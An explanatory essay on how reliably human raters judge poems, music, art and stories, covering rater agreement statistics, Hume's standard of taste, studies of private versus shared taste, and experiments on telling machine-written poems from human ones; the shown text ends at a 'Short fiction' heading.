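# Can human raters judge the quality of art, music and writing that may be machine-made?

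## What would it mean to judge quality reliably in art?

Human evaluation of creative work means asking people to pick the best of several poems, songs, pictures or stories, or to score each one. Researchers use the answers to compare AI models with human artists. AI companies use such answers to train models to produce more of what people chose. Both uses assume that the answers carry information about quality, which is hard to check because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare them with.

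The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to write in February 2025. One is in rhyming couplets, and its fish meets each day "with love and grace". The other rhymes every second line and uses the old joke about a goldfish's three-second memory. Lambert asks which is better without saying which model wrote which. Judges in studies that compare AI with human artists have the same task, though one of the two works is usually a person's. If the judge is working for an AI company, the answer is combined with thousands of others and used to make later models slightly more likely to write poems like the winner.

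Lambert contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer. Researchers call a task verifiable when someone can check the answer, as with a proof or a program that comes with tests. Some requests for poems are partly verifiable. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes a pair of poems written for the request "a short poem about dogs". The losing poem, which has whiskers, moonlit schemes and "tiger eyes", is plainly about a cat, so a judge can reject it without having any view about poetry, which isn't possible with the goldfish pair.

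Preference-based training uses choices like these to change a model. The company starts with a model that can already follow requests and has it produce two or more outputs for each request. People pick the output they prefer, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, on those picks so that it can score new outputs in place of the human judges. The company then adjusts the first model, over many rounds, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a chosen set of material. Companies use a reward model because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent.

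Judgments of taste do enter this process. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories labeled with human preferences. According to Lambert, most popular image generators show the user several pictures for each request, and the companies fine-tune on the one the user selects. Some preference labels don't come from readers. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a collection of about 100,000 story pairs. For some of them, the researchers checked 20 pairs and then assumed that a model guided by human-written continuations would write the better story.

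### Three questions inside one choice

Whether judges can tell who made a work, whether they agree with one another, and whether they pick the better work are three separate questions. A judge's choice between two poems is easily mistaken for evidence on all three. A reader may spot the machine's poem every time and still prefer it. A hundred readers may agree almost unanimously on which poem they prefer without knowing which one a machine wrote. If readers cannot tell two sets of poems apart, the poems may still differ in quality, because the readers may be missing whatever makes one set better. Similarly, an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether a text, song or picture was machine-made, would not measure quality even if it were perfectly accurate.

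Agreement is the easiest of these to measure, and people often use it in place of the others. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of data annotation, which includes labelling and scoring material for AI systems, and found that teams often treat agreement as a proxy for truth. The paper explains the problem using two terms from the social sciences. Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

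*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reliability in medical tests, which are whether one observer gives the same verdict on the same case twice and whether different observers give the same verdict. A judge of poems with settled but eccentric taste could be reliable in the first sense but not the second, giving the same verdicts each time while disagreeing with other judges.

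Errors also come in two kinds, random error and bias. Random error, from a tired judge or a stray click, scatters in all directions, and averaging over many judges shrinks it. Bias leans one way, and averaging doesn't remove it. If every judge slightly favours the longer poem, the average of a thousand judges will favour it more dependably than the average of ten. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that a rule can be consistently wrong. Always picking the longer poem would be a highly consistent rule of this kind.

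### How much agreement is agreement?

Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of poems and pick the same winner in 60 of them. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It takes the amount by which the judges beat chance and divides it by the most they could have beaten it by. These judges beat chance by 10 pairs out of a possible 50, so their kappa is 0.2. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Here, a kappa of 0.2 means that the judges disagree on a fifth fewer pairs than they would by chance, 40 instead of 50.

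Two judges can match by chance in more than 50 of 100 pairs. If both habitually pick the left-hand poem 70 times in 100, they will match by chance in 58 pairs (49 where both pick left and 9 where both pick right). The same 60 matches then give a kappa of about 0.05.

No value of kappa shows that the judges are right. If every pair contains a better poem and the two judges make their mistakes independently, they would be expected to agree on 60 of the 100 pairs whether each picks the better poem about 72% of the time or the worse poem about 72% of the time.

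Two panels of raters can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) had each scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well. One worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The experts were also consistent among themselves, but the two panels' average scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they may have been reacting to the article. An AI judge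 (a language model asked to do the scoring) agreed moderately well with the experts and not at all with the crowdworkers.

Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The experts' agreement is also somewhat suspect, because they could see one another's first scores before scoring a second time. Still, the two panels cannot have been measuring the same thing, and no one could have discovered this from the crowd's agreement alone.

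### What could make a judgment of taste correct?

Raters can at least check a summary against its source article, but it is unclear what they would have to get right about a poem for their judgment to be valid. There are three main accounts of this, and "reliable" means something different under each.

On one account, the better work is the one that most people prefer. A judge is then reliable insofar as their choices predict everyone else's, and a panel is reliable insofar as it predicts the wider public's. The public as a whole cannot be wrong on this account, though a panel can be if it is unrepresentative. This account best fits preference-based training, and it makes the problem look like one of sampling. But counting preferences does not settle whose preferences should count. Narayanan's two panels were both made up of people, so the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.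 Similarly, a poem that pleases most readers once, on a phone, may not please most of the readers who buy poetry.

A more sceptical account holds that there is nothing to judge beyond what each person likes. David Hume describes this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), though he argues against it. On this view, "All sentiment is right" because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself, so a thousand people may have different feelings about the same object without any of them being mistaken. Disagreement between judges would then be no defect, and reliability would depend only on each judge's consistency and honesty. The data could still be bad if readers would choose a different poem next week, or if their choices reflected the order of the poems or a guess about what the employer wanted instead of what they enjoyed. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers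 follow their instructions or their own values, and notes that preferences may shift as a person labels many examples in a row. But even with good data, a result such as "60% chose the machine's poem" would only count how many people preferred it, and calling the poem better would mean nothing more than that.

Hume thought the view that all tastes are equally valid fails when works differ greatly in quality. Ranking John Ogilby, a minor translator, level with Milton would seem as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. He thought it equally absurd to rank John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison, but *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since kept far more readers than Addison's essays. Hume held that beauty lies in human feeling, but that some people are better placed to have that feeling than others. A good judge has sound sense and a delicate taste, has practised in the art,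 has compared many works of the kind, and is free from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other calls it good apart from a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both. When the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The story shows how a fact can vindicate a judgment of taste. A researcher could run a version of it by slightly damaging a good poem and seeing who notices. The story also shows that agreement is a limited measure, since the two tasters disagreed about the fault and both were right.

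Two more parts of Hume's account apply to paid raters. He says a judge must go through a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused, and because some beauty is "florid and superficial" and pleases at first but then loses its appeal. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a work processing fluency, and people can mistake that ease for quality. A rater who reads two goldfish poems once each and then clicks on one is judging from the kind of first reading Hume warned about. Hume also uses time as a test of quality. Fashion, envy and authority can raise or lower a reputation for a while, but Homer was admired in ancient Athens and was still admired in London in Hume's day.

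Under this account, a rater is reliable if their quick choice predicts what good judges would settle on after long acquaintance. Nobody can run that test on a poem written last week. The nearest practical substitute is to ask expert judges, who have professional training or standing in the art, and compare them with general readers, who have neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that Hume's critics first objected to a circular definition, in which good art is what good judges approve and good judges are those who approve good art. The five marks of a judge avoid this circularity, but deciding whether a critic's taste is delicate enough is another value judgment. Hume replies that these are questions of fact, to argue over with evidence. That seems right for practice and comparison, which leave a record, but less convincing for delicacy.

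Hume did not expect good judges to agree on everything, either. He wrote that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he regarded such differences as blameless. So on his view we should expect a kappa well below 1 even from an ideal panel, and it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is blameless and how much is error.

### How the tests work

The experimental counterpart to Hume's demand for freedom from prejudice is blind evaluation, in which the organisers do not tell judges who or what made each work. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes an ordinary example, in which three non-experts compared 150 pairs of unlabelled answers from two versions of a model, shown in random order. Two favoured the same version, by 77 to 58 and by 82 to 51, while the third split 68 to 70. Judges in a blind evaluation can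 still guess who or what made a work, and they may mark it down just because they suspect a machine did.

In a labelled evaluation the organisers name the maker as human or AI, truthfully or falsely. The change in rating that comes only from this information is the label effect. Whether it counts as prejudice depends on whether the maker's identity is relevant to quality, which philosophers dispute. To measure it, researchers use a crossed design, which varies the real maker and the stated maker separately. Invented numbers show why this matters:

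| Average rating out of 10 | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written poem | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Machine-written poem | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Both poems score a full point lower under the AI label, and the machine's poem scores half a point higher than the human's under either label. A study that used only truthful labels would have compared 6.5 for the human's poem with 6.0 for the machine's, and readers would have seemed to prefer the human's poem.

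The form of the answer also matters. Judges can rate each work alone, perhaps with a rubric (a written list of criteria), or choose between two. *UniCreative* (2026), which covers the training of models for creative writing, favours pairs, arguing that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. Two judges may give the same poem an 8 and a 6, yet both prefer it to another poem. But a choice between two poems doesn't show how good either one is. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, so a pair of bad poems still produces a winner. The record can also lose how strongly a judge preferred one work. In some early work at the AI company Anthropic, judges marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and the researchers then reduced it to a win or loss for training.

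Studies with yes-or-no answers often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of a yes for one kind of work divided by the odds of a yes for another. Suppose readers say they would recommend 75 of 100 machine-written poems and 50 of 100 human-written ones. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, for the machine poems and 50 to 50, or 1, for the human ones, so the odds ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and a ratio below 1 would favour the human poems. Readers in this example recommended only one and a half times as many machine poems as human ones, so an odds ratio of 3 does not mean three times as many recommendations.

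## How far do judges agree when no machine is involved?

Scientists who review manuscripts for journals are experts, and much of what they judge can be checked, but they agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that roughly a third of the variation in scores came from the manuscripts rather than the reviewers.

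Kappa may understate how much reviewers agree, because it falls when most verdicts are in the same category, as with the two judges who both habitually picked the left-hand poem. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (2013) criticises the usual kappa, drawing on records from a German journal where reviewers recommended revision more often than acceptance or rejection. The paper favours an alternative version of kappa and reports substantial agreement about acceptance but not about rejection.

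Nobody has found one main cause of the disagreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian research funders. It tested whether disagreement was linked to factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several were linked, but most of the effects were small.

Agreement about creative work can be just as low. Spangher and colleagues collected published figures on it. Screenplay scores from the Black List, a service that evaluates scripts, had intraclass correlations of 0.29 to 0.37. Ratings of how funny 10,000 short texts were, with 20 raters per text, reached only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. But three trained coders reached 0.82 on whether television scenes contained absurd humour. Most of the high figures in the collection come from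 trained coders using fixed definitions. People seem to agree much more about what a work contains than about how good it is.

### Judges who disagree with themselves

Judges disagree partly because the same judge can score the same thing differently on a second try. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested this by including three samples from the same bottle among the 30 wines that each panel tasted. He tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. About 10% of them kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. According to Phoenix New Times, scores for the same wine typically varied by four points either way, so a judge might give one bottle an 82 and later a 90. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, so they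 may be better at rejecting bad wines than at ranking good ones.

People are more consistent when rating pictures than in the harder test of tasting thirty wines in a row. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, twice, a week apart. On average, a woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 for the paintings and 0.80 for the faces. But the ratings of two different women correlated at only about 0.2 for the paintings and about 0.5 for the faces. Carelessness can't explain the low agreement on paintings, since the women's second ratings largely matched their first.

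### Shared taste and private taste

Leder and colleagues used a method from *Once more* (Honekopp, 2006), a study of facial attractiveness. Every judge rates every item twice, and the researcher splits the variation in the ratings into parts. Shared taste is the variation that arises because some faces score higher with everyone. Private taste is the variation that arises because a judge likes a particular face more than other judges do, both times. Error is whatever changes between the two sessions without a pattern. The private share is the private part divided by the sum of the private and shared parts.

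Honekopp found that private taste influenced judgments of faces about as much as shared taste did. Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer reached a similar estimate from an online test with more than 35,000 participants, as Medical News Today reported. For abstract paintings, Leder and colleagues found a shared part of 0.46 and a private part of 1.34, so private taste made up about 74% of the total. The figure for faces in the same study was 36%. Both percentages rise somewhat if a judge's general tendency to give high scores counts as private taste.

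These percentages depend on which items the researchers choose. If all the paintings are about equally appealing, judges have little to agree about and private taste looks more important, so Leder's team picked some that people had liked and some that they hadn't. The participants were mostly psychology students without art expertise. Abstract art may also be an extreme case, because it has no recognisable subject for viewers to respond to in common.

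Half of the women were instead told to ignore their own taste and rate how much other people in general would like each picture. A rater who has to choose on behalf of a typical user has a similar task. The private share for paintings fell only from 74% to 68%, so these women also mostly disagreed about what other people like.

### What averaging does

Two women's ratings of the paintings barely matched, but Leder's team calculated a reliability of 0.92 from the same data. This figure, Cronbach's alpha, estimates how closely a panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same size. Averaging mostly cancels out individual tastes, as it does random errors, and leaves the tastes the raters share.

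If *r* is the typical correlation between two judges and *k* is the number of judges, the reliability of their average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is 0.2, one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.2. The average of ten judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.71, and the average of 48, about the number in each of Leder's groups, has 0.92. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which 66 people rated how sarcastic synthetic speech sounded. One listener's ratings had a reliability of only 0.15, but the average of all 66 also reached 0.92.

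Averaging does not make any individual judge more reliable. With *r* at 0.2, even a perfectly measured average would account for only a fifth of the variation in one woman's ratings. The average reliably describes the group and can be the right measure for choosing which painting to put on a poster, but it is a poor guide to what any one person will like. Honekopp argued that experts on facial attractiveness had mistaken high alphas for proof that people largely share their standards of beauty.

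### Why people agree more about faces than about art

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared how far people agree about pictures of faces, landscapes, architecture and artworks. According to *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), people rated how pleasing they found the pictures in one task, and in the other they pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen for longer. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, followed by landscapes, and little about architecture or art. Each person's own answers were about equally consistent for every kind of image, so people weren't simply answering at random about the art.

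In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) measured agreement as the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. This is higher than the correlation between two individuals, because the average is less noisy than a single person's ratings. They recalculated the levels of agreement from Vessel's data with this measure, then applied it to voices. In the voice study, 62 listeners rated 22 trained singers who sang and spoke the same material in several styles.

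| What people rated | Correlation with everyone else's average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 |
| Speech as if to an infant | 0.54 |
| Lullabies | 0.51 |
| Operatic singing | 0.49 |
| Pop singing | 0.40 |
| Building interiors | 0.40 |
| Building exteriors | 0.38 |
| Speech as if to adults | 0.36 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Vessel's explanation is that judgments of faces and landscapes are more likely to affect everyday decisions, which leads different people to value similar features. People tend to like symmetrical faces, for example, and landscapes with open views and water. For most people, little depends on whether they like a painting, so their tastes have no such reason to converge. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024) fits the idea that people learn their taste in art. Environment, including influences that family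 members share, seemed to determine how typical a person's taste in abstract images was, while genes seemed to have no effect.

The results for voices fit this less well. Bruder and colleagues found that listeners agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, and least about pop. They had expected the most agreement about lullabies, which exist across cultures, and the least about opera, which requires a specialised technique. Agreement was also much lower about speech to adults than about speech to infants, though both are equally natural. Low agreement about art seems well established, but the reason for it is less clear.

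### Predicting the winner without the music

Agreement also depends on how far apart the works are in quality, which music competitions can help test. In experiments that Tsay published in 2013, people saw or heard six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions and guessed which one had won. A random guess would be right a third of the time. As *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) summarises the results, people with little or no experience of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video but only 25.5% from sound alone. Professional musicians did no better, at 46.6% from video and 20.5% from sound.

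Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, repeated the test with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips. People who saw silent video again picked the winner more often than those who heard the music, at 38.7% against 29.7%, though the gap was smaller than in Tsay's study. The researchers then used new clips from comparable performances and showed each winner with one runner-up, so that guessing would be right half the time. People who saw silent video chose correctly 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. Finally, the researchers paired winners with players whom the juries had eliminated in earlier rounds. With this larger gap in quality, people who heard the music chose correctly 68.4% of the time, while those who saw silent video did so 45.2% of the time, again no better than chance.

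The effect of sight has also appeared with clips other than Tsay's, however. Vogt and colleagues ran their own version with longer excerpts from the semi-finals of four violin competitions, matching the music and the camera angle within each set of three players. Their 104 participants picked the winner 50.5% of the time from silent video and 35.1% from sound.

The studies define the right answer as the jury's choice, and juries can usually see the players. If silent video predicts the winner, the players' movements may reflect real skill or may have swayed the jury, and the results don't show which. The results do suggest that listeners can hear a large difference in quality within six seconds, but that a short excerpt barely helps them pick the jury's favourite from several excellent players.

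### Experts who do agree

Judges of creative work sometimes agree much more than this. In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, people who know a field independently rate a set of works for creativity. They receive no definition of creativity, and they compare the works with one another instead of with an ideal. Amabile defines a work as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree it is.

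Spangher and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile in which 13 judges used the technique on student writing. Ratings from pairs of judges correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, more than three times the figure for Leder's paintings. Each correlation compares only two judges, so the size of the panel cannot have inflated it. An alpha for the whole panel would be weaker evidence, because 13 judges who correlated with one another at only 0.3 would still produce an alpha of about 0.85.

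These judges may have agreed so well for several reasons. Student writing probably varies more in quality than the playing of competition finalists or the manuscripts that scientists thought worth sending to a journal. Asking how creative a work is also leaves less room for personal taste than asking how much the judge likes it. And experts may have learned the same standards from similar teachers. If that is the main reason, their agreement doesn't show that the standards are good. Even so, the result rules out the view that judgments of creative work are always close to random.

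### When judges can see one another's choices

The arithmetic of averaging assumes that judges decide independently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, examined what happens when they don't. In the experiment, known as the Music Lab, 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could compare how the same songs did in each world.

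In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people choosing independently. The worlds also produced different hits. Both effects grew when the researchers ranked the songs by downloads instead of arranging them at random. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Someone looking at only one world would have seen listeners who seemed to agree strongly and no sign that other worlds had favored different songs.

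Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the songs' real popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) report in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* that the very best songs eventually recovered. They also repeated the Music Lab design with pictures of imaginary hybrid animals, all generated by a model, so the maker did not vary. Again, seeing other people's votes made success more unequal and harder to predict.

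Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They found that other people's choices affected which songs visitors tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Epstein and colleagues describe a later laboratory study in which participants had time to try all ten songs, and the experimenters found no social influence. So social influence probably has little effect on a paid rater who reads two poems in full without seeing vote counts. It is more likely to affect votes on a site such as Reddit, where a story's early popularity affects how many people read it.

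### Comparing this with judgments of AI work

Low agreement about AI work doesn't prove that AI caused the disagreement. In research on AI-generated humour that Spangher and colleagues cite, three comedians rated the originality of 240 jokes with a kappa of 0.19. Journal reviewers agreed about as little, with an average kappa of 0.17. The same caution applies when writers disagree about machine-written prose or scientists disagree about machine-written hypotheses.

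To show that AI lowers agreement, researchers would need to give the same judges human and machine works and ask the same question about both. The two sets would also need to vary in quality by about the same amount. If a model's poems were all about equally competent, judges would agree less about them than about human poems of mixed quality, even if machine writing were no harder to judge.

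## Can readers tell machine-written poems and stories from human ones, and which do they prefer?

The best-known experiment on this question, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), compared poems by famous poets with ChatGPT's imitations. Porter and Machery collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They chose short poems and avoided each poet's most popular ones. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems "in the style of" each poet and kept the first five it produced, regardless of quality.

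In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each read ten poems, five by one named poet and five ChatGPT imitations of that poet, and said whether a human or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They judged the imitations human more often than the real poems. The five poems they least often judged human were all by human poets, and four of the five they most often judged human were by ChatGPT.

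In the second experiment, another 696 people all read the same ten poems, five real and five imitations, and rated them on 14 qualities such as rhythm, imagery, beauty and originality, using seven-point scales. The researchers told one group that poets had written everything, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing. Readers rated the imitations about one point higher for overall quality, and higher on every other quality except originality, where the two sets were level. The largest gap was in rhythm. Every imitation scored higher than every real poem on overall quality. Readers who believed AI had written the poems rated them about 0.8 points lower than readers who believed poets had.

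### Why it matters that readers did worse than chance

Readers who see no difference between two sets of poems will be right about half the time. Over 16,340 guesses, chance alone would almost always give a score between 49% and 51%, so the readers' 46.6% is too low to be bad luck. They must have noticed a real difference between the human poems and the machine imitations and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They must also have tended to make the same mistake, because differing hunches would have cancelled out.

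If just under 7% of judgments followed a cue that was always wrong and the rest were random guesses, the score would be 46.6%. The readers' agreement with one another was also barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.005. So most of them were mostly guessing, with a slight shared lean toward the wrong answer.

Rhyme may have influenced readers' guesses. Every line rhymed in 89% of the imitations but in only 40% of the real poems, and readers seemed slightly more likely to think a human had written a fully rhymed poem, though the evidence was weak. Porter and Machery put more weight on how easy the poems were to understand. When readers explained their answers, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about the real poems and 29 times about the imitations. For example, T.S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", one of the real poems, mocks the readers of a defunct newspaper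 and mentions a 17th-century French moralist, while the imitation of Plath was about being sad.

Their explanation is processing fluency, meaning that people who seldom read poetry find the plain poems easier to understand and so like them more. These readers also expect to like human poems more than machine ones, so they conclude that a person wrote the poems they enjoy and dismiss the ones that baffle them as machine-made nonsense.

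Part of this explanation has good support. Readers can't have rated the imitations higher simply because they mistook them for human work, since two of the three groups had been told who the author was. The third group guessed the author after rating each poem, and once the researchers took the ratings into account, the imitations were no more likely than the human poems to be judged human. That fits the explanation, but readers may also have marked down poems they already suspected were machine-written, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers also inferred how hard the poems were to read from the poems themselves and from readers' comments, rather than measuring it.

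### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and was appalled. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he agrees with Porter and Machery about why readers liked the imitations, but thinks the word "indistinguishable" is wrong. He found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems. Some lines are barely English, such as "Lost in thought and deep combat". Of the imitations, only the Shakespeare sonnets resemble the original poet's style.

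The imitations do resemble one another. Nearly all use four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. Davis proposes crediting a poem to ChatGPT if it has that form, or is a single couplet or a Shakespearean sonnet. This rule is right about 88% of the time for both the imitations and the real poems. Among the real poems, it wrongly credits ChatGPT with one by Ginsberg and the five Shakespeare sonnets. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, so it would probably do worse on poems from another model. When he tested it on an anthology of 702 human poems, it was right 85% of the time.

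Davis thinks the readers scored low because they didn't know ChatGPT's verse and probably didn't know much about poetry either. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were "not familiar at all" with their assigned poet. He expects they would have scored very well after seeing five human poems and five by ChatGPT, though he didn't test this. Porter and Machery found that readers with more experience of poetry did no better. But their study included very few regular readers of poetry, so this is weak evidence that experience doesn't help.

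Davis also thinks the choice of poets put the human side at a disadvantage. Most of them were not writing for a mass audience, and four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English. He suggests that Longfellow, Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have done better. He also points out that one of the "imitations" is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, another begins with a famous line of Byron's, and a third begins with a whole stanza by Dickinson. The experiment marked readers wrong for calling these human. But three poems out of a hundred can't explain the result, because even if every reader had called all three human, a score of 50% would have fallen by only about 1.5 points, and the actual shortfall was 3.4.

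General readers disagreed with critics long before machines wrote poems. Davis recalls *Practical Criticism* (1929), in which the critic I.A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell, some students praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, a sonnet by John Donne got a cold reception, and one student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read.

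The study gives good evidence that people who rarely read poetry can't pick out ChatGPT 3.5's imitations without preparation, and that they like them better on a first reading. The two kinds of poem do differ, since a rule about stanzas and rhyme can mostly separate them. The study also doesn't show that the imitations are better, unless "better" just means what these readers preferred. Davis calls it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem is superior to the imitation, but allows that it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerier imitation. The preference result rests on ten poems, one per poet, so the readers who rated quality never saw a poet's work next to an imitation of the same poet.

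### When people choose the machine's best poems

Porter and Machery kept the first five poems because an earlier experiment had shown how much selection matters. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the first two lines of poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several continuations of each. For some readers, the researchers picked the best continuation, and for others they drew one at random. Readers saw ten pairs, each with the poet's version and the machine's. One set of readers could earn money by identifying the human poem, and another said which they liked more.

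| Average out of 10 pairs | Machine poem drawn at random | Machine poem picked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about the author | 6.55 | 5.37 |
| Choices in favour of the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

When the researchers picked the poems, readers were no longer reliably better than chance at identifying the author. Selection had much less effect on preference, as readers still chose the human poem more than 60% of the time, and knowing which one it was made no difference. So people can prefer human work without being able to identify it.

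In an earlier round of the same study, amateurs wrote the human poems in a few minutes. Readers correctly identified the author 50.2% of the time, but still preferred the human poem in 57% of pairs. Because readers were paid for correct answers, lack of effort is a less likely explanation for their failure to tell the poems apart.

Hand-picked poems make a model look better than its typical output, so a test that uses them measures the picker's judgment as well as the model. That is a fair test of how people use AI if they generate several drafts and keep one, but a poor test of what the model does on its own. Judged on unselected output, the change between GPT-2 and ChatGPT 3.5 is large, because Porter and Machery's readers preferred ChatGPT 3.5 poems to human ones even though nobody had picked out the best.

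### Newer models in Czech and Hebrew

In the closest later parallel, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues in Prague (2025) gave GPT-4.5 the first part of a Czech poem, asked it for one more stanza and used whatever it wrote. Their 126 participants, mostly students and acquaintances, each judged 16 single stanzas, some by the model and some from the original poems. Participants correctly identified the author 45.8% of the time, almost exactly Porter and Machery's figure. Their accuracy was close to chance for nonsense verse, at 51.4%, but only 40.2% for modern poems.

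The reason again seems to be that the machine's stanzas were easier to understand. On a scale from 0 to 4 for making sense, the human stanzas from modern poems averaged 1.6 and the machine's averaged 2.5. Readers also liked the machine's stanzas more overall, by 2.0 to 1.4, and the more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to tell correctly whether a human or a machine wrote it. The gap in liking was wider between stanzas readers believed were human, which averaged 2.3, and those they believed were AI, which averaged 1.0. Marklová and colleagues acknowledge that believing a machine wrote a stanza may have made readers dislike it, or the reverse. The design may also have lowered the human poets' ratings, since a stanza from the middle of a poem can seem obscure without the lines before it.

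In *Creating a digital poet*, a Hebrew study, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) gave a model more help. They spent seven months putting GPT-4 through a kind of poetry workshop, with exercises, criticism and revisions. They then had it write 30 poems and kept 18, mainly to avoid near-duplicates. Fifty humanities students and graduates each read three of these poems and three by established poets. They judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of GPT-4's poems to be written by a human.

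With only 150 judgments of each kind, the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 points in the wrong direction to about 18 in the right one, so the study can't rule out that these readers had some ability to tell the poems apart. But Davis's rule would not have helped them, because a cue that works for one model and language can be useless for another. ChatGPT 3.5 almost always rhymed in English, while GPT-4 wrote coherent free verse in Hebrew but never rhymed consistently.

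### Short fiction

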